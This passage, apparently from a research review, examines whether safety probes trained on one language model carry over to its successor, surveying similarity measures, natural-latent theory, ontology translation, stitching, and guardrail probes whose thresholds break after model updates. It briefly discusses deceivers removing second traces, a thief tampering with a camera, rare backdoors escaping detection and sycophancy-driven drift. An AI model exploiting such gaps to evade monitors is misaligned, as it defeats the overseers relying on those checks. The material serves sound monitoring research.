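Some readers of the post doubted that the case was realistic. One argued that Alice and Bob hold nearly opposite beliefs, and that two models trained on similar data would not differ in that way. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other. A third questioned whether stability was desirable, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change the concepts scientists use across a whole field. For the developers, such a change could be both useful and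 a problem. A single document disclosing that a popular library contains a backdoor would add very little to the training data but could change how the successor represents every program that uses the library.

Wentworth and Lorell later found a partial fix. They build each agent's latent by redrawing each observable at random given all the others. Latents built this way match, to within a bound, across agents with similar predictions. But the bound, which they call mediocre, loosens as the number of observables grows. The result also covers only latents built by this method, and nobody has shown that trained networks form theirs similarly.

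### Concepts that leave one trace

The redundancy requirement excludes many of the concepts that matter most for safety. A flaw in a program may depend on one line of one file, with no sign of it in the other files. Someone planning a fraud may behave exactly like an honest colleague until they commit it. Deception is especially likely to fail this requirement, because a competent deceiver tries to remove any second trace. In the Alignment Research Center's vault scenario, the thief's tampering prevents the camera picture from revealing whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence cannot be redundant between the camera and anything else.

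Developers can choose the two parts of the world, and a better choice can help. Let X₁ be a program's source code and X₂ the result of an exhaustive attack on it. If attacks succeed on all the flawed programs and no others, the flaw is perfectly redundant. This holds even if no human could find the flaw by reading the code, since redundancy requires only that the code determine whether the flaw is present. But agreement now requires the two models to predict the attack's result equally well from the code. They will do so for familiar flaws but not for a subtle flaw that only the successor can recognise, which is where developers most need the old check to carry over.

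The approximate guarantees can also miss rare concepts, because they are all averages. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines approximate determination as a remaining uncertainty close to zero bits, and cautions that this may not amount to determination in any other sense. If one program in a thousand contains a hidden backdoor, the total uncertainty about whether a given program has one is only 0.011 bits. The tighter bound in the coin example is 0.058 bits, about five times as large, so a successor model could satisfy such a bound while representing nothing about backdoors.

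Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not provide a practical translation. In the exact case, one could in principle take the successor's internal state, generate any version of the first part of the world compatible with it, and read the old concept from that. For a language model, this would mean turning activations back into text and giving the text to the older model, which would reveal little about how the successor interprets it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

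### Translating by matching structure

De Blanc's 2011 method produces a translation between an old ontology and a new one. It treats each ontology as a finite list of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent then senses. A computer searches for two probabilistic maps, one from the new states to the old and one back. To score a pair of maps, it starts from a new state, converts it to old states, predicts the effect of an action with the old model and converts the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's prediction, the better the score. The computer also runs this test in the opposite direction and compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense. The score doesn't depend on the names of the states, and if the two ontologies have identical structure, an exact one-to-one matching gets a perfect score.

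If no exact match exists, the search returns a compromise expressed in probabilities. For example, when the corridor turns out to have five cells instead of four, no new cell matches the old second cell, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. The new second cell matches only the first distance, and the new middle cell matches only the second. The old third cell is the mirror image of the old second, so the search split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two. Translating the middle cell into the old ontology and back returns it to itself only 28% of the time, compared with about 85% for an old inner cell translated into the new ontology and back.

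The goal of standing at the right end carried over unchanged, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps to explain why. The agent can tell that it is at the right end either from what it senses now or from what it would sense after stepping left and then right, because only an agent that started at the right end would be back there. Both corridors give the same predictions about these two observations, as long as they start with the same probability of being at the right end. The right end is therefore redundant, and any ontology that explains both observations has to contain it.

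De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's senses and actions stay the same. Its search can also get stuck. It found several different solutions from random starting points, and the published maps are the best of ten runs. The method does not bound the error in any particular concept. Its score adds up the mismatches over all the states, so in a large ontology the total could be good even if one state had no real counterpart, and the goal might depend on that state.

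## Measurements of similarity between networks

To test whether real networks converge, researchers run two models on the same inputs and compute a score for how similar their internal representations are. Most use either the mutual nearest-neighbour score or centred kernel alignment (CKA). These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, and much of the dispute over the platonic representation hypothesis is about why they differ.

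### Two scores

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures whether two models place the same inputs close together. For each input i, researchers list its k nearest neighbours in both models, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and count the inputs that appear in both lists. The score is the average share over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

CKA uses every pair of inputs. Researchers subtract each model's average representation from all its representations, then calculate the inner product for every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other. Summing over all pairs i and j,

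CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other, and lower the less they have in common.

Suppose programs A, B and C sort lists, and programs D, E and F check passwords. Each of three models represents a program by a single number, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Program | Reference model | Shuffled model | Stretched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
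| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 21 | 23 | 21 |
| F | 23 | 21 | 200 |

With k = 1, the neighbours of A to F in the reference model are B, A, B, E, D and E. In the shuffled model they are C, C, A, F, F and D. No program keeps its neighbour, so the score is 0. With k = 2, every program's neighbours are the other two in its group, in both models, and the score is 1. CKA is 0.97. (When each representation is a single number, CKA is just the squared correlation.)

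The stretched model differs from the reference model only in the position of F. Every program keeps its nearest neighbour, so the score at k = 1 is 1, but CKA falls to 0.38.

The neighbour score therefore ignores distances, the order of neighbours within each list, and everything outside the lists. Both scores ignore rotations, including the quarter-turn that broke the developers' probe. CKA also ignores shifts and uniform changes of scale, and it barely changes when inputs that are close together are rearranged. It does detect the hidden layer that multiplied code length by 10, which scores 0.71 against the original.

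### Similarity that rises with ability

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k set to 10. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than were models that solved few. Sixty of the 78 models had an older design and were trained contrastively, many of them on synthetic images, so some of the weak models may have differed because they were trained on different images.

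They then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Each image–caption pair counted as one input: the vision model processed the image and the language model processed the caption. Because they didn't know in advance which layers to compare, they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models. Longer and more detailed captions also raised the similarity scores. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, scored higher than models that had seen only images. Training the CLIP models further on image classification lowered their scores.

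Even so, the top score of 0.16 means that an image and its caption shared on average only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. It then compared which items each model places closest together, because it may not matter whether two models agree exactly on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

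### Scores that rise by chance

Larger models usually have wider representations and more layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both can raise a similarity score even if the models have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA in particular. If two models assign random numbers to every input, each number in one model will correlate slightly with each number in the other by chance in any finite sample. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so they cannot cancel out. For d random numbers per representation and n inputs, the chance score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for representations of 256 numbers and 0.8 for representations of 4,096. Real representations vary along fewer independent directions, which lowers their chance scores, but the scores still tend to rise with width. The chance level of the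 neighbour score for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

A model's depth affects its similarity scores because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 12-layer and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. Since each score is partly due to chance, the highest of 3,200 will usually be higher than the highest of 384.

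Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for the true pairing of images and captions, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Reassign the captions to images at random, using the same reassignment for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation. Do this many times, for example 200.
3. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order, and take as the threshold τ the score that only about 5% of them exceed.
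4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the true score is below the threshold.

For example, a small model might have a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger model a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so corrected similarity falls with model size even though raw CKA rises.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as before. The correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA (the version defined above) and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. CKA and the neighbour score differed in the same way when the researchers replaced the images with video.

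Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that responds only to inputs close together. It showed no similarity after correction, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances to them. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard this as refining the platonic hypothesis, because models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours. Their method can provide evidence that two models are more similar than chance, but there is no natural unit for how similar they are.

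### Neighbours in a larger collection

A collection of 1,024 images is sparse, so an image's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it. If the collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both pair them. In a collection of a million, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so the two models' matches differ even though both are reasonable.

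Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 images and captions but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score still fell as the collection grew when they used larger models or other model families, chose the best layers again for each collection, or replaced the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words.

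Pairs of models that process the same kind of input scored much higher. At k = 1, OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The difficulty of picking the same neighbour out of a large collection therefore can't alone explain the low scores between images and text.

When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, k, in proportion to the collection, keeping it at 1% of the samples, the score for images and text was stable. They take this as a sign that the original test was coarse. Ten neighbours among 1,024 samples are about the nearest 1%, equivalent to the nearest 10,000 in a collection of a million, and a group that large might contain most of the vehicles or most of the churches. In their view, the "local" similarity that remained after the shuffling correction and the "global"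 similarity that disappeared both reflect the same broad agreement about categories.

A defender of convergence can reply that the agreement is still far above chance. Ten random picks from 15 million would overlap by less than one part in a million, so a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level (the paper's own figure is lower, about 800 times). Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, whereas these agree on about 1% of close neighbours. The remaining matches are also weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, because most of the examples the researchers inspected in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

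The rise in similarity with ability also depends on scale. In the million-sample collection, better language models were no longer clearly more similar to DINOv2 at k = 10, but they were when k was 1% of the collection. Even in the original test with 1,024 samples, the trend has weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that score higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were less similar to DINOv2 than the trend among older models would predict. The trend partly continued when ability was measured in ways closer to text prediction. These tests kept the vision model fixed, so they don't show what happens when both kinds of model improve.

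Short captions might explain part of the gap, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using generated captions of different lengths. Longer captions raised the similarity between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA reached 83 to 92% of its level between vision models. A stricter measure, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances, reached only 51 to 58%.

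The researchers traced the difference between the two measures to a few broad directions. When they kept only the three directions in which each model's representations varied most, the rank correlation between one vision and one language model was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55 but hardly changed CKA, because the first three accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Models of the same kind were also similar in the other directions, so those directions weren't noise.

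Real collections also contain many captions that fit the same picture. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated captions per image, or several generated images per caption, the ordinary neighbour score fell. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because a picture's nearest neighbour may now be another picture with the same caption. A modified score that allowed for the extra matches stayed stable.

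### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on distances, while the neighbour score covers only close pairs and depends only on which inputs they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole collection of inputs but ignores distances.

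They connect all the inputs in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins every input to the rest, directly or through other inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the reference model above, the tree is A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F. The shuffled model's tree shares only B–C and E–F with it, so the score is 0.4. The stretched model has the same tree, so the score is 1.

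Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, even after the shuffling correction. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related at the larger scale as well as locally.

They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge, after adjusting for overall scale. At a moderate setting, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39, and the average scores fell to about 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. Stricter weights lower any score, so the fall alone is weak evidence, but the rise with model size also flattened for both. This suggests that the important difference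 between CKA and the neighbour score is whether they use distances, not how large a region they cover.

However, the trees reflect less global structure than they seem to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the reference model, four of the five links are of this kind, and only C–D reflects how the two groups of programs are arranged. In tests on vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that this number rises with model size. The evidence for convergence in large-scale structure is therefore much weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests.

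### Why the studies seem to disagree

Shi and colleagues arrange tests of similarity by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. If two models give the same distances between all inputs, they must also order the pairs of inputs the same way, from closest to furthest. If they share that order, they must also rank the other inputs the same way by distance from any given input, and so have the same nearest neighbours. None of these implications holds in reverse. For some pairs of tests, neither is stronger. For example, two models can have the same trees but different neighbours, and vice versa. The tests therefore form a branching order, called a lattice.

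The platonic hypothesis in its idealised form predicts the strongest kind of similarity, because the contrastive learners in the proof by Huh and colleagues agree on all distances. The measurements that support the hypothesis test one of the weaker kinds, since they compare only neighbours. Two models can easily have the same neighbours without agreeing on all distances.

The number of neighbours and the size of the collection also matter. If k stays at 10 while the collection grows, the ten nearest inputs lie closer, so the test measures agreement at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to this change of scale. Both papers imply that vision and language models agree more at a coarse scale than at a fine one, so they differ here mainly in emphasis.

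Researchers disagree more seriously about how to correct for chance. When they correct the best score among many pairs of layers, the pair with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair that matches best. If some layer becomes much higher-dimensional as the models in a family get larger, the threshold can rise faster than the score, and the correction then removes the upward trend in similarity. Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

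| Language model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. The correction may therefore have partly caused the loss of the CKA trend, so whether networks converge at the global scale is still an open question.

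It isn't strong evidence for global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the representations. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, CKA and the neighbour score both showed clearly positive trends when the researchers trimmed extreme values, as Huh and colleagues did, but strongly negative trends when they didn't.

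Results from Shi and colleagues imply that vision and language models differ in how they order distances, as well as in how they stretch them. If the order were the same, some rising curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves and found that, for the median pair of models, the curves explained only 0.04 to 0.12% more of the mismatch than a straight line did, depending on the layer. The gain was below 10% for all 136 pairs.

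Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, networks trained with two different contrastive objectives differ by pure stretching. Their distances have the same order but different sizes, so their neighbours match exactly while CKA stays below 1. But among image networks trained with the same two objectives, all 64 pairs fell short of the researchers' standard for agreement even on neighbours.

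### Successive language models share a modality

Most of this dispute is about comparing vision models with language models, which lack close-range agreement. That agreement is much stronger between a language model and its successor, which both process text.

Shi and colleagues measured how quickly the neighbour score at a fixed k falls as the collection grows from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. Each doubling cut the typical score by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, about 14% for two vision models, and less than 1% for two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from several families and developers ranked the distances between captions of the same class of object in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

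Two networks that differ only in their starting values are the easiest case for finding similarity, and OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B share a developer and a training recipe. A successor with new data and a new design would probably match its predecessor less closely. Even the OpenLLaMA pair scored about 0.6 at k = 1, which means that the nearest neighbour differed between the two models for about two captions in five.

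The developers with the code probe need the models to agree at close range. A vulnerable function and its corrected version may differ by a single line, so any competent model will place them near each other and near other programs that do the same job. Two models could agree completely on that and still disagree about which of the two functions is more like other unsafe code, just as the reference and shuffled models agree at k = 2 and disagree at k = 1. A comparison using a large collection of very similar programs and a small k would be more informative than these studies, which used images, video, audio and captions.

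A high neighbour score also wouldn't guarantee that the old probe can be translated, because translation requires a map between the two models' representations. The reference and stretched models have identical nearest neighbours, but the best linear map from one to the other accounts for only 38% of the variation.

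## Where language models agree with one another and where they differ

An average similarity score can hide differences that matter to developers. Two models might agree on easy problems but not on hard ones, or represent a question similarly but answer it differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested both possibilities in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 16 language models from 8 families 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each problem, they recorded the representations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer.

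### Problems that most models fail

The main comparison covers 14 of the models, or 91 pairs. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems. Adding two models with about 70 billion parameters did not change the pattern, which also appeared in four base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. If models converged because they were all getting closer to the truth, they should instead be most similar on the problems they get right.

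Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas science problems can be solved in many ways. They have not tested this explanation.

These scores are weak evidence that the models share any understanding of the problems, because untrained models scored even higher in a separate comparison. The models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Wide representations inflate CKA, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the neighbour score was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). A random network tends to give similar representations to prompts with similar wording, so two such networks can score high without having learned anything. Training may have replaced some of this similarity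 based on wording with similarity based on meaning, but neither score separates the two.

### Before and after the answer takes shape

Usama and Chang also trained probes on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

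The size of this drop is doubtful. The same paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, without explaining how this fits with 0.274. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which studies linear maps between late-stage representations, reports moderate to high CKA for most pairs of models trained to follow instructions.

In another test, researchers examined whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then used it to predict a second model's correctness from the second model's representations. The probe was right 66% of the time, only about 3 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Even this gain may have come from recognising the subject of a problem, if some subjects were easier than others. The paper also does not describe a map between the models, which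 a probe needs if their widths differ.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness from each model's activations. This changed only 1.5% of answers, but the test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so if every model took part, about one answer in 70 changed. In a larger test of eight models, on problems that at least ten models had solved, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers.

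The models therefore didn't need those directions for most of their answers to fairly easy problems. They may still use information about correctness, because it may also exist in other directions or in a nonlinear form. The small effects also provide little evidence about other shared concepts. A signal that a problem is easy would predict a correct answer without helping the model work it out, so removing that signal should change few answers.

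### Moving a fact from one model to another

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models, each trained on text in a single language. The models had the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training texts, so shared wording can hardly explain any agreement between them. When two models read translations of the same sentences, their last-layer similarity (CKA) averaged 0.78 over 36 pairs of languages. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the translations. Similarity rose as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, so it increased with learning here, unlike in the comparison with untrained models.

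For each pair of models and each layer, the researchers then fitted a rotation on a few thousand translated sentences. To find out whether one model could use another's information, they transplanted facts about capital cities:

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its representation of "France" at every layer.
2. They rotate each saved representation into the German model's coordinates.
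3. The German model reads the same sentence in German, but about another country, such as Japan.
4. At the word for Japan, the researchers overwrite the German model's representations with the rotated ones, from a chosen layer up to the last.
5. The German model finishes its computation. The transplant counts as a success if the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than it did without the transplant.

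Transplants from English into five other languages succeeded for 66 to 85% of country pairs. Transplants within a single model, which need no rotation, succeeded for 76 to 98%. English representations transplanted without the rotation succeeded less than half the time, and random vectors with the same mean and spread succeeded about half the time.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, which can be high because of information that neither model uses. In this test, the German model's attention and later layers had to turn the transplanted numbers into a prediction. The researchers also fitted the rotation on ordinary sentences, using representations pooled over the whole sentence, so the rotation could not simply have learned which capital belongs to which country.

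The result is more modest than the percentages suggest, because a test counts as a success if "Paris" becomes more probable, even if it doesn't become the German model's answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate from English to German fell from 85% to 80%. For six other kinds of fact, such as the author of a work or the continent of a country, the success rate ranged from 47% to 79%. It was always higher than for random vectors, although three of these tests were small.

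An affine map, which is more flexible than the rotation, reproduced the second model's representations more accurately but did worse in the transplants. It tended to make both capitals more probable, and often gave the original country's capital a higher probability than the transplanted country's. A map with a smaller average error can therefore be worse at carrying a particular concept, which matters to developers who want to translate a probe.

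### Successive versions of a model

Some successors are copies of the older model with further training, while others start again from random weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to tell them apart by their mistakes, since models with a common ancestor tend to give the same wrong answers. This test suggests that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM 4.7 on GLM 4.6, but trained GLM 4.6 and GLM 5 from scratch. The evidence is thin because each pair of models in the study had only 7 to 71 questions that both got wrong.

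Two successive versions of a model can be almost identical by CKA, yet a probe calibrated on the first can perform worse on the second. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then used the same probe and threshold on a newer model. Between the base models Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, CKA was at least 0.993 in every layer they compared, but the probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts on Llama 3.1.

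| Update | Chance that a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (base) | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (Instruct) | 0.981 → 0.981 | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B (Instruct) | 0.979 → 0.975 | 1.0 times | 74% → 70% |
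| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 0.978 → 0.977 | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% |

The base models received a different set of prompts from the other models. For Llama Instruct and Qwen, the standard text around each prompt also changed with the update, which may explain some of the difference.

In all five updates, the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. The old threshold also worked well in the Qwen and Phi updates, but in the other three, the share of harmless prompts flagged either more than doubled or fell by more than 90%. CKA cannot detect the simplest cause of such a change, a shift that raises or lowers every score. Developers can easily correct the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, as Shire and Kim did in nine tests on updates to base models.

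These probes worked on the newer models without any map between the old and new coordinates. If a newer model had started from new random weights, its coordinates would have been unrelated to the older model's, and an unchanged probe should have ranked prompts no better than chance. The companies therefore probably built these successors from the older models' weights, which makes them an easier case than a successor trained from scratch.

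A base model and its further-trained version can differ more at some points in the prompt than at others. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked both versions of several models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In three model lines, CKA between the two versions was at least 0.97 at the tokens of the text. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, the median was only 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the line. Two Gemma 3 models changed more, with medians of about 0.8 at the tokens of the text and 0.2 to 0.3 at the last token.

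Laubrock then swapped representations between versions in two of the lines. When the base model received the further-trained version's middle-layer representations of the text, its judgements did not change. When it received those at the tokens after the text, its judgements became at least as poor as the further-trained version's. In one of the two lines, representations of the text also contributed in lower layers. Further training had therefore mainly changed how the models used the text they had processed. This supports the direction of the drop that Usama and Chang reported, because they also measured at the last token.

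However, further training doesn't change everything involved in answering. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version. The late attention heads, which move information between tokens, retrieved answers almost equally strongly in both. Further training instead amplified the components that carry an opinion stated by the user. Such a change could push a successor towards the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude.

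Comparing models only on text they did not write can also miss differences that appear when a model writes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared the directions of eight features in a base model and its instruction-trained version. When the instruction-trained model read text it had not written, seven of the eight directions were broadly similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When it processed its own output, the cosine similarity was negative for every feature. A map fitted on ordinary documents might therefore fail while the successor is writing its answer.

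### Which distinctions models share

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models, including old and recent designs. The rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Correlations usually fall when the range of distances is narrower, which may explain part of the difference.

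To find out what the models agreed about, the researchers changed the sentences that one model in each pair received. Paraphrasing them lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. In another set of sentences, adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. The models may still represent these roles in similar ways, but the researchers averaged each sentence's representations over all its tokens, which could have blurred the distinction between roles.

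Whether code is safe can depend on the order of its steps. A program that checks a password before opening a file may be safe, while one that opens the file first is not. Agreement between two models about a program's general subject, or even about negation, would not show that they agree about order.

The developers have the best chance of carrying over their probe if they apply it to the successor's representations of the code itself, probably in the middle layers. In those layers, the rotations between monolingual models matched translated sentences most accurately, and Laubrock found little change in the representations of the text. The probe is more likely to work for familiar kinds of flaw than for subtle differences between similar programs, and the developers may need to reset its threshold. Even if the probe works, it would not show that the successor's answers can be trusted. Models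 and versions differ most at the tokens where they form an answer, so a successor could represent unsafe code just as its predecessor did and still give a different verdict.

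## Joining parts of different networks and mapping between them

A similarity score shows how alike two networks' representations are, but not whether one network could work with the other's. Stitching tests this directly. Researchers run the early layers of one network, the sender, convert the resulting representation with a small trained map, and feed it into the later layers of another network, the receiver. For an input x, the stitched network computes

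F(x) = B_late(S(A_early(x))),

where A_early is the sender's layers before the join, B_late is the receiver's layers after it, and S is the map, usually affine. Researchers train only S and leave both networks unchanged. If the stitched network performs about as well as the receiver does alone, they call the two networks compatible at that layer. For the two simplified code models, a perfect stitch from the successor to the older model turns (a, b) into (b, −a).

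Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image networks. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to argue for what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Networks trained on the same data usually stitched together well, even when they had different starting values or training objectives. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Mai, Zhang and colleagues put the typical loss of accuracy in such experiments at 0 to 10%.

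### Describing inputs by shared anchors

Two networks can also exchange representations without a trained map. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples called anchors. With anchors a₁ to a_k, an input z becomes the list

r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(a_k))].

Here E(z) is the network's own representation of z, and sim is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) compares the anchors to landmarks on a map, because you can locate a place if you know how close it is to enough landmarks.

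Suppose the developers choose two pieces of safe code as anchors, one long and one short, and then a new program arrives.

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 (safe, long) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Anchor 2 (safe, short) | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| New program | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Similarity of new program to anchor 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of new program to anchor 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

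The two models' coordinates differ but their similarities match, so a probe that doubles the first similarity and adds the second gives safe code a positive score and unsafe code a negative score in both models. The developers could train the probe on the older model and use it unchanged on the successor.

This works only if the two models agree on angles. Suppose another successor keeps the older model's axes but multiplies code length by 10. For unsafe, long code, the similarities change from (0, −1) to (0.97, −1), so the probe's score rises from −1 to 0.94 and the probe classifies the code as safe. A fitted linear map would correct this by dividing the length by 10. Since the evidence that models agree on distances is disputed, developers who can fit a map have good reason to prefer one.

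### Networks that fit together without sharing information

Networks with similar representations should stitch well. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) supports this by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA. But networks that stitch well don't necessarily have similar representations, which is the main objection to using stitching as evidence of shared concepts. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that relied on entirely different information.

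Smith and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise the digit while the colours varied at random, and another to recognise the colour while the digits varied at random. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network, using pictures in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

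The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers trained another sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The receiver's later layers were now classifying colours, and the stitched network sorted the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own task.

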